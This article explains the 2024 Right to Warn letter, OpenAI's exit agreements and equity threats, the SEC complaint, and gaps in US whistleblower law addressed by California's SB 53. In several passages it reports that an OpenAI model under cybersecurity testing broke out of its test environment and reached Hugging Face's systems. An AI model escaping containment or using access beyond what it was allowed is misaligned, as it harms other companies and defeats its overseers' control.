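# The 2024 Right to Warn letter, the SEC complaint about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, and California's SB 53

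## Why existing law did not cover warnings about AI risk

In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, challenged the contracts that kept them from speaking publicly about the risks of the technology they had helped to build. The dispute began with OpenAI's exit paperwork, which required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or give up their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. An open letter followed within two months, as did a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares and other investments. In 2025, California enacted SB 53, which protects some AI employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law.

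American whistleblower law in 2024 mostly protected people who reported illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the Right to Warn signers came from conduct that no law forbade.

### People and dates

Thirteen people signed the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, known as the Right to Warn letter. TIME counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind. Six signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the exit agreement, signed under his own name.

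- **17 May 2024:** The news site Vox reports that OpenAI's exit agreement forbids criticism for life, in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog.
- **22 May 2024:** Vox obtains leaked company documents that, according to Gizmodo, senior executives had signed.
- **23 May 2024:** OpenAI frees most former staff from the ban on criticism, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).
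- **4 June 2024:** The thirteen employees publish the Right to Warn letter.
- **1 July 2024:** Anonymous whistleblowers' representatives write to the SEC's chair about a complaint already filed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.
- **13 July 2024:** The Washington Post reports the complaint, a date given by Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) in a letter to OpenAI.
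- **October 2024:** OpenAI (2024) publishes its internal policy on raising concerns.
- **29 September 2025:** Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53, in force from 1 January 2026.
- **12 January 2026:** OpenAI (2026) publishes a revised policy on raising concerns.

### Contracts, secrets and reports

OpenAI's exit agreements contained both a confidentiality agreement, often called an NDA, and a nondisparagement clause. An NDA forbids someone to disclose a company's non-public information, while a nondisparagement clause forbids them to criticize the company. An engineer bound only by an NDA could tell a newspaper that her former employer is careless, as long as she disclosed nothing confidential. A nondisparagement clause would forbid her to say so even if every fact she cited came from the company's website.

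Often nobody knows beforehand whether a court would enforce such terms. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees labour relations in private companies, sharply restricted nondisparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2023. Its decision did not cover supervisors, according to IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024). Courts sometimes refuse to enforce NDAs against genuine whistleblowers on public policy grounds. But few employees want to be the test case, and the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* (2025) points out that a contract can silence people even when a judge might throw it out.

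The duty to keep trade secrets does not depend on a contract. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, are an example. Someone who wrongfully reveals a trade secret can be sued and even prosecuted. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover an employee who discloses a trade secret to warn of a danger that involves no suspected violation.

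A protected disclosure is a report that an employer may not legally punish someone for making. Whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it. Punishing someone for a protected disclosure is called retaliation. Dismissal is the most obvious form, and CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide for California lawyers, also lists demotion, cuts in pay or hours, harassment and reassignment to undesirable work.

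Employment is at will by default in nearly every American state, which means an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, without stating a cause, for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower statutes add to the forbidden reasons. If no whistleblower statute covers a warning and no other exception applies, the company can legally dismiss the employee for giving it, even if the company admits that this was the reason.

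### A patchwork of statutes

The United States had no general federal whistleblower law for private companies in 2024, and still had none in August 2026, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Congress had legislated one sector at a time. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin) lists protections for nuclear energy in 1978, the federal civil service in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. Railways and food companies also have their own statutes. In finance, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the 2008 crisis.

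In 2024, AI had no whistleblower statute of its own, so employees had to rely on laws written for other purposes, which applied only if the facts happened to fit. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that Sarbanes-Oxley may protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules, but OpenAI was not publicly traded in 2024. The July complaint relied on a separate SEC rule against impeding reports to the agency.

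Some of these statutes protect reports even when no law has been broken. Bullock and Arnold (2025) collected examples in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to a California policy group. A railway worker is covered for reporting "a hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith. A federal employee needs only a reasonable belief that the report shows a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state that goes beyond violations of law, but the Illinois wording that Bullock and Arnold quote also covers substantial and specific dangers. Legislators therefore had workable language for protecting warnings about lawful dangers, but they had never applied it to AI companies in California, where most of the leading ones have their headquarters.

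### California Labor Code section 1102.5

The statute that mattered most to AI staff, California Labor Code *Section 1102.5* (2024), applies to public and private employers in every industry. When the legislature passed it in 1984, it covered only reports to government agencies. Justice Liu (2023) describes its expansion in the California Supreme Court decision *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* In 2003, after false business reports by Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, legislators added protection for employees who refuse to take part in illegal acts, along with a civil penalty of up to $10,000. In 2013 they extended the section to reports made inside a company.

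It covers employees but not contractors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this gap as especially serious in this industry, because AI companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong about the violation. The protection also applies when reporting is part of her job, as it is for a safety tester.

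An employee may report a violation to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The law also covers testimony to a public body conducting an inquiry. It does not cover reports to newspapers, outside researchers or the general public.

In the Kolla's case, a nightclub bartender complained to the owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. A lower court held that she had not "disclosed" anything because the owner already knew, but the California Supreme Court disagreed. Under that ruling, an AI employee who tells her manager that the manager has broken a regulation has made a protected disclosure, even if the manager already knew.

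An employer who retaliates can owe the employee the $10,000 penalty on top of other remedies, and a court can award attorney's fees. Two features of the text weaken its protection for AI staff. The section does not stop an employer from acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a company could plausibly argue that unpublished test results are trade secrets. Its ban on any "rule, regulation, or policy" that blocks protected reports also does not mention contracts. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the same phrase in an early draft of SB 53 probably would not cover an NDA written for one individual.

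California law does cover some reports of danger itself, but only danger to workers. The official employee notice published by CSUDH, a California state university, lists unsafe working conditions among the things a whistleblower may report, "with reference to employee safety or health". That category does not include a model that could help a stranger attack a power grid.

### False statements and failed tests

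Suppose two people work for the same AI company in California. One, a finance analyst, discovers that executives told investors a new model had passed its safety tests when they knew it had failed. Deceiving investors like this violates federal securities law, whether or not the company is publicly traded. The analyst reports it to the SEC. Section 1102.5 protects her because she is an employee who told a government agency about what she had reasonable cause to believe was a violation of a federal statute. If the company fires her for the report, she can sue.

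The case is different if the company has told investors nothing about the tests and has only promised, voluntarily, to test its models before release. A safety tester might see the model fail, see the company release it anyway, and report this to a state agency. Like the worker in the first case, he is an employee and has gone to a permitted recipient, but he has no violation to point to. In 2024 the main promises of this kind were what a letter to OpenAI from members of the U.S. Senate (2024) called "voluntary commitments", made with the White House the year before, and breaking one was not in itself an offence. The tester therefore has a weaker legal position than the first employee, even though his information may be more alarming.

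A good lawyer for an employee who warned about AI risk would look for a violation of existing law. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company that finds its model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and then misrepresents the test results in public. They think a prosecutor might be able to bring successful charges after a disaster, since some American criminal laws are very broad. But they call the illegality "highly uncertain" and doubt that an employee fired for a confidential report to the government would have any legal recourse. Without the public misstatement, the employee would have little to report beyond the danger itself. The misstatement gives him his best chance, because if investors or customers relied on it, he could argue that he was reporting fraud or a deceptive practice.

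The one fallback is a claim for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, which judges in many states allow. In *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, Gantt thinks that an employee dismissed for disclosing a serious risk might win such a claim. But employees have to decide whether to speak before a court has ruled on which public policies count, and the answer varies by state.

Something similar to the tester's case happened at OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company's safety team had rushed its testing of GPT-4o, released that May, to meet a launch date the company had set. Grassley cited the report in his letter, including employees' admissions that the company had "squeezed" the process. Luskin uses the episode to argue that a federal law should protect reports that a company has broken its own safety protocols.

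In 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen this coming and told the government. The break-in itself might well have counted as a violation, but a statute that protects reports of violations is a poor fit for a warning given before one has occurred.

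The requirement of illegality has a purpose. A law that protected every disclosure about an advanced model would, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring someone who knew them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. These are good reasons to control who receives a report, but much weaker reasons to leave the safety tester unprotected, since he went to a state agency in confidence and published nothing.

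Legislators could close the gap by protecting reports of serious danger directly, as the railway statute does, or by turning the voluntary promises into legal duties, so that section 1102.5 would cover reports of breaches without being amended. Bullock and Arnold told the California policy group that legislators did not need to pass another law protecting AI employees who report violations, because California already had one. SB 53 uses both methods, though it limits the direct protection to certain employees and to very large harms.

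## How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

Former OpenAI employees said very little, even though the company could no longer dismiss them. Kelsey Piper (2024) gave a reason on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. The exit agreement banned former employees from criticizing the company for life and threatened their vested equity. Five days later, she published a second Vox article that reproduced the contracts.

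### Vested units that the company could cancel

OpenAI was private and gave its staff profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of any future profits. Unlike the shares that employees receive at a listed company such as Google, the units could not be sold on the stock market. According to Vox, equity often made up most of what an OpenAI employee expected to earn.

Staff held their units in Aestas Management Company, LLC, which had a stake in Aestas, LLC. In a limited liability company (LLC), the owners' rights depend largely on a contract among them. The contract here was OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), and its rules on leaving applied to each employee through the management company. Its first page carries a warning that the company "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to make one.

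Under the standard schedule, units vested over four years, a quarter on the first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly instalments. A researcher who left after exactly three years would have vested 75% of her grant and would lose the other 25%, which is normal. She would probably think of the 75% as hers, like salary already in her bank account.

Under Section 7.5(c) of the contract, that assumption was wrong. She had 60 days from the day she left to sign "a general release of claims" in the company's favour. If she did not, the company would cancel all her units, including the vested ones, effective the day she left. She would also have to return any payouts she had received on them since then.

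The contract let OpenAI write other promises into the general release, beyond the usual promise not to sue, and make the vested units depend on those as well. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and the few limits on what OpenAI could ask for preserved rights such as indemnification (having the company cover certain legal costs) and claims over later conduct. None of the limits concerned speech. A new employee who read section 7.5(c) closely could still have expected to sign nothing worse than a promise not to sue, because that is what a general release ordinarily is.

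An employee might have objected that a promise not to criticise someone is not part of a release of claims, and that she had met the condition once she waived her right to sue. This argument seems reasonable, but she would have had to make it with her equity at stake, against a company that could point to the words "acceptable to the Company".

### What a departing employee signed

The process began with a letter. In the 2024 version, OpenAI (2024) told the departing employee that her units would stop vesting on her last day and that she had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". A contract titled "General Release" came with the letter or soon after.

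A contract normally binds only if each side gives something, which lawyers call consideration. Under paragraph 1 of the release, OpenAI's consideration was to let the employee keep her own units that had vested by her last day. Under paragraph 2, she would get nothing else, so there was no severance pay or new equity.

The employee's list of obligations was much longer. She gave up almost every legal claim she might have against OpenAI, including claims for wrongful termination, retaliation and whistleblowing, except those the law does not let anyone waive. She also agreed not to interfere with the company's relationships with its staff, suppliers or investors.

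The nondisparagement clause, in paragraph 14, covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI, its officers, directors, investors or affiliates, if made in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It had no end date, which is why Piper described the ban as lasting for life, and no exception for true statements. The condition about harming OpenAI's reputation might have left room for a dry technical paper with an unflattering result, but a former safety researcher who told a newspaper that the company was being reckless would have had a hard time relying on it.

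Paragraph 10 required her to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". She could tell only her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children, and she was liable if any of them told anyone else. Since the ban on criticism was one of the terms, she could not explain to a reporter why she had no comment. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it.

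People who signed could still lose their equity. Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI established a breach, it could recover the units, damages and its legal fees. These penalties also covered breaches of confidentiality, and paragraph 12 defined confidential information broadly enough to include the company's "staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies". Disputes over the terms went to private arbitration in San Francisco, with no judge or jury, and the loser would generally pay the winner's legal fees.

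The release still allowed an employee to file charges with a state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigations, but she gave up any money that such a case might win her from OpenAI. The July complaint was about whether terms like these broke the SEC's rules. The release also preserved rights under federal labour law that no contract can waive. On its face, then, the contract mainly restricted disclosures to the press and the public, which section 1102.5 did not protect anyway.

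### Seven days to decide

Paragraph 24 made the release void unless the employee signed it within seven days. Vox found this deadline in two of the cases it reviewed. The Aestas contract allowed 60 days, so an employee who missed the seven-day deadline still had more than seven weeks to save her units, but she would have needed OpenAI to supply a new release to sign.

A week is very little time to find an employment lawyer and get advice on a 25-paragraph contract with millions of dollars potentially at stake. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was "true for everyone", and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

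Piper asked four experts in employment and labour law about that last claim. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, and most technology workers would expect to sign one, but they would not expect to have to promise silence to keep equity that had already vested.

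Most of the former employees gave in. One man turned down the first agreement and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him different papers, in which it no longer threatened to cancel his units but warned that if he did not sign he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He could keep his units but might never be able to sell them.

### Control over sales

In a tender offer, investors or the company itself offer to buy equity from the people who hold it. For staff at a private company, this is often the only way to turn equity into money. CNBC (2024) reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had held three rounds, in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024. Someone who missed the first round had to wait almost two years for the next.

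The Aestas contract gave the company control of these sales. Nobody could transfer units without its consent. In a tender offer, the manager (an OpenAI entity that Altman signed for as chief executive) decided the price, the timing, who could take part and how many units they could sell. Section 7.8(g) also let the company buy out a former employee at any time, at its "sole and absolute discretion", for the fair market value of the units. A forced sale at the current price could be a heavy loss for somebody who expected OpenAI to become far more valuable.

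Section 7.5(d) also allowed the company to cancel the vested equity of people removed from the LLC on certain grounds. One of those grounds was the company's own good-faith finding that a person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. A former employee planning to criticise OpenAI in public might worry about that phrase. Vox described the power somewhat more broadly, as applying to any employee whom the company terminated.

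OpenAI already gave former staff worse terms than current staff in share sales. CNBC (2024) later reported that former staff usually sold months after current staff and that, in at least two tender offers, they could sell no more than $2 million of equity, compared with $10 million for current employees. Vox asked OpenAI whether it had excluded former employees from sales as a tactic, or planned to. A spokesperson answered that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". That answer was about price, while the former employee's letter was about whether he could sell at all.

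### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He resigned in 2024 after losing confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI describes as AI systems generally smarter than humans). He refused to sign the release because he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI.

TIME puts the value of Kokotajlo's equity at about $2 million. Any such figure is an estimate, because the units had no public price and their value depended on profits that might never come. Kokotajlo guessed that they made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and he believed he was giving them all up when he refused.

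After refusing to sign, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined OpenAI. But he had not promised to refrain from criticising the company, or to keep such a promise secret. In May 2024 he could therefore confirm publicly what refusing had cost him, while those who had signed were not supposed to discuss the terms at all.

### What the leadership knew

On 18 May, the day after Piper's first article, Sam Altman apologised on X. He wrote that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" that should never have been there, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that his team had caught it about a month earlier and that the delay "is on me".

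Then Vox published the documents. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed the exit letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman's name appeared three times on the signature page of the Aestas contract, which contained the 60-day condition and the company's powers over sales.

The signatures are stronger evidence against Kwon than against Altman. The 60-day condition in the Aestas contract is on page 51, in dense legal prose, and mentions only a release of claims. Chief executives sign long documents that their lawyers have prepared, and Altman could have signed this one without knowing that his staff would use the clause to extract promises of silence. Kwon signed as general counsel, the company's top lawyer, and the letter he signed was short and stated in one plain sentence that people had to sign a release to keep their vested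 units. The emails about deadlines also show that people at OpenAI were routinely making the threat in the spring of 2024. The papers are strong evidence that senior managers knew, or had every reason to know, that vested equity was at risk. They suggest, but do not prove, that Altman himself knew, and OpenAI did not help his case by giving Vox no direct answer about the apparent contradiction.

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a weekly staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Futurism reported that Altman told an all-hands meeting he had not known about the clause, shortly before Vox published the documents bearing his signature. A year later, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed the episode in a court declaration connected with Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.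 He stated that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge and involvement, according to Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025).

Markov's account calls for some caution because he had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor. But a large part of his savings was still in OpenAI equity, and he told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His declaration gives an insider's judgement of Altman's honesty, but Goldman, in reporting on it, mentions no message or witness that would settle what Altman knew before May 2024. OpenAI did not comment directly on the accusation.

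### How an unused threat can keep people quiet

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never carried out the threat in the exit papers. A spokesperson told Piper, "We have never canceled any current or former employee's vested equity," and added that the company would not do so to people who declined to sign. Piper's sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

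Nobody has produced a case of cancellation, so the defence may well be accurate, but it is a weak answer to the complaint that the contracts silenced people. If everyone signs and then keeps quiet, the company has no reason to cancel anything. The lack of cancellations is therefore what one would expect whether OpenAI never meant the threat or the threat worked every time.

Suppose an employee holds units worth $2 million and thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that OpenAI would take them if she gave a critical interview. On average, the interview would cost her $100,000 and earn her nothing. If the units are most of what her family owns, that figure understates the risk, because losing them would be ruinous. Even if the clause is invalid, she has to prove it in arbitration and risk paying the company's lawyers if she loses.

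Secrecy made it harder for employees to judge the risk of refusing to sign. An employee who knew that a colleague had refused and kept his units might have refused too. But people who had signed could not discuss the terms with former colleagues, so employees had little chance to compare experiences. They could rely only on the text of the contract and an email telling them that their equity could be affected.

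OpenAI's control over tender offers also made the threat last longer. Former employees of a listed company can sell their vested shares and then say what they like. Former OpenAI employees had to stay on acceptable terms with the company until it next let them sell, and until the following sale if they reached the limit on sales. OpenAI could exclude a critic from a sale and still truthfully say that it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity.

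No one knows how much criticism the contracts prevented. People who leave a company also keep quiet out of loyalty or caution, or because they have no complaints, and ordinary confidentiality covers much of what they might want to reveal. The threat did not stop everyone. On 17 May, a few days after announcing his resignation, Jan Leike, who had led the team working on the control of future superhuman AI, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Piper's first article appeared the same day, and OpenAI had not yet withdrawn any of the terms.

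### What OpenAI withdrew in May 2024

On 23 May OpenAI sent former employees a memo acknowledging that it might have told them to sign a release with a nondisparagement provision in order to keep their units. According to CNBC (2024), which saw the memo, the company promised that, whether or not they had signed, "OpenAI has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units." If the company kept its word, Kokotajlo still had the equity he thought he had given up.

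OpenAI also promised not to enforce nondisparagement or non-solicitation terms that former staff had agreed to (non-solicitation terms bar people from recruiting old colleagues or approaching the company's customers). It said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," the company said. These commitments went well beyond Altman's apology five days earlier, which had dealt with the equity but had not released anyone from terms they had already agreed to.

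The one stated exception was that OpenAI did not release people whose nondisparagement agreement was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg accordingly reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. The exception has some logic, since each side received something in return and neither can fairly drop the bargain alone. But people with the standing to negotiate are more likely to have mutual agreements, and their criticism may carry the most weight. The release also left the ordinary duty of confidentiality in place.

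Outsiders had trouble working out who was free to talk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a proposal posted online soon after the memo, pointed out that the old contracts had required secrecy about the nondisparagement clause, so a silent former employee might be bound by it or might have nothing to add. The proposal invited people free of the clause to say so publicly and kept a spreadsheet of the answers. Few people had confirmed their release by then, from which the proposal inferred that OpenAI had probably not written to everyone. That is weak evidence, because many people who receive such an email will not want to announce it.

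The Right to Warn letter of 4 June asked AI companies, in its first principle, to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks. OpenAI had dropped its own standard clause twelve days earlier, after a week of press coverage and questions from its staff.

OpenAI kept its power over equity sales for longer. Piper noted in May that the company had not promised to let people sell whether or not they had signed the exit agreement or criticised it. OpenAI moved towards that commitment in June, after the letter, when it told staff that current and former employees could take part equally in its annual tender offers. CNBC reported that it had also walked back the provision that some feared would let it force people to sell. When OpenAI arranged another tender offer at the end of the year, Fortune (2024) noted that earlier rounds had penalised former employees who joined competitors, and that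 the rules were now looser.

Even under fairer rules, former staff still depend on OpenAI for a chance to sell their shares. In July 2026 Ho, a former researcher who had just founded a start-up, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about" his vested OpenAI equity. It was a "huge proportion" of his net worth, and he could not yet sell it. OpenAI has since bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

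## The letter's argument and its four principles

The Right to Warn letter, which is about a page long, explains why the public depends on AI companies' employees to learn about the dangers of the technology. It asks the companies to adopt four principles that would let those employees speak about these dangers.

### Thirteen signers and three endorsers

Of the eleven signers from OpenAI, five former employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six, two of whom had also left, signed anonymously. Two more signers came from Google DeepMind: Ramana Kumar, a former employee, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Nanda was the only named signer still working at a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most advanced models. He had earlier worked at Anthropic, also a frontier company, which may be why a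 Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2024) placed some of the signers at Anthropic.

Three computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter without signing it. *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, an Associated Press report in The Star, notes that Bengio and Hinton had shared the highest award in computer science. Their support gave credibility to the letter's warnings about advanced AI, but none of the three worked at OpenAI or could testify to how it treated its staff.

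The signers did not all have the same complaint. Kokotajlo had lost confidence in OpenAI. Nanda wrote that he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. He said he had signed partly to show that the letter "was not just about singling out OpenAI". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced Nanda's statement in *OpenAI #8*.

### The argument in seven steps

The signers wrote their case as continuous prose, but it breaks down into seven premises:

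1. Advanced AI poses serious risks. They range from deeper inequality, through manipulation and misinformation, to a loss of control over autonomous systems that could end in human extinction.
2. AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are.
3. The companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and "bespoke structures of corporate governance" are not enough to change this.
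4. They have only weak duties to share some of this information with governments and no duty to share it with civil society, and the public cannot count on all of them to volunteer it.
5. As long as governments do not oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
6. Broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be at fault.
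7. Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

The signers added that some of them feared retaliation. They cited sources for the first premise and mostly asserted the rest. This is understandable in a one-page letter, but it leaves a lot to check.

### The danger, and what the companies know about it

To support the claim that AI is dangerous, the signers pointed to statements by AI companies, governments and outside experts. Anthropic, for example, wrote in March 2023 that if someone built a system much more competent than human experts, and its goals conflicted with ours, "the consequences could be dire" (quoted in TIME's *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public*). Researchers outside the companies were also worried. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI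 Impacts, cited by Fortune (2026), the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems.

These are opinions about something that has never happened, and in 2024 a sceptic could fairly ask for more than that. *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a Platformer newsletter article published the same day as the letter, complained that the harms from language models over the past year had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". That is much harder to say after the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Concern inside the companies has also spread. In July 2026, according to Fortune, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter about the dangers, a hundred times as many as signed the 2024 letter.

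The argument also applies to risks less severe than extinction. If a company's software might break into other companies' computers, the public has a strong interest in what the company's staff know.

Shortly before the letter appeared, Helen Toner, a member of the OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman in November 2023, gave some evidence of how much insiders know that outsiders don't. She said Altman had given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company, so the directors could not judge how well those processes worked. Toner was on one side of a bitter dispute, and her word does not settle it. But if she was right, important safety information had not reached even the board, let alone the public.

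The signers revealed very little. Platformer found only one specific complaint in the New York Times interview that accompanied the letter. Kokotajlo said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signers may have had nothing worse to report, or, as Platformer suggested, their agreements may have stopped them from reporting it. An outsider could not tell which. That uncertainty supports the signers' demand for a safe way to report concerns, but their silence is not evidence that the companies were hiding something terrible.

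### Money, governance and the duty to disclose

OpenAI had a bespoke governance structure in which a nonprofit board controlled the business and could put safety ahead of profit. When the board dismissed Altman, most employees threatened to quit. He returned within five days, and most of the directors then left. The episode is the obvious example of a special structure giving way under commercial pressure, though the signers did not mention it. Hilton made a related point about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for testing dangerous capabilities. He called it "well-drafted and thorough", but said the teams applying it might have little recourse if the company gave them too little time.

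The same episode complicates the claim that employees can hold their companies to account. Platformer noted that the staff who backed Altman held equity that could be worth millions if the company did well commercially. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a 2025 paper on outside audits, treats new model releases and rises in a company's market value as possible collective rewards that make staff more likely to censor themselves. Most employees therefore share some of their employer's financial incentives. Those who are willing to speak anyway are all the more valuable, but there are unlikely to be many of them.

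The signers were about right in June 2024 that companies had only weak duties to disclose. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required AI companies to tell the Department of Commerce about their development and safety testing plans, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Laws passed since then have made the signers' claim partly out of date. SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain incidents to the state of California.

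In September 2026 OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose four commitments include working with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) compares such promises with OpenAI's conduct that summer. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. It kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman responded, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

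Koch and his co-authors are not neutral, since they help AI whistleblowers and want better protection for them. But the delays, which happened months after SB 53 came into force, are still good evidence for the signers' view that not all companies can be relied on to share bad news.

### Why employees matter, and what keeps them quiet

Bullock and Arnold note that information about AI risks can also come from sources other than employees, such as safety evaluations before release, third-party audits, registration requirements and incident reporting. When they wrote in 2025, the United States had mostly not made these mandatory. In 2026 outsiders discovered some of what OpenAI's systems had done, but only after those systems had reached other people's computers. An employee who saw the problem during testing could have warned people earlier.

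The signers limited this premise to the period before effective government oversight exists, which was probably too modest. Securities trading is one of the most heavily regulated activities in the United States, and the SEC still relies on insiders. Bullock and Arnold report that the agency has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since its award programme began in 2012. Even regulators who receive many official reports benefit from people who can tell them when a report is false.

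The signers complained of "broad confidentiality agreements", which OpenAI had kept when it dropped its nondisparagement clause in May.

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded the AI evaluation group METR, doubted that money was the main reason people kept quiet. She had signed OpenAI's exit agreement, and as far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected what she did. In her experience, confidentiality agreements were one of the biggest obstacles to criticism, but companies could also quietly make life harder for critics, for example by collaborating less with them on research or mistreating their friends who still worked there. Another obstacle was that many researchers wanted to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that better contracts would remove only some of the pressure.

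Nondisparagement clauses also lasted longer at Google than at OpenAI. In November 2026, Google DeepMind staff were petitioning their employer to remove one that applied even after they left, according to a Washington Post report summarised in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google replied that it did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees. It had begun to remove the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One employee asked why a company would keep a term it does not intend to use, and concluded that the purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

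The last premise, about the law, was accurate as the signers put it, since they did not claim that whistleblowers had no legal protection. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts whistleblower protections in more than fifty federal statutes. These statutes fit AI companies badly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that public employees generally have stronger protection than private-sector employees, while private companies build most of the large models.

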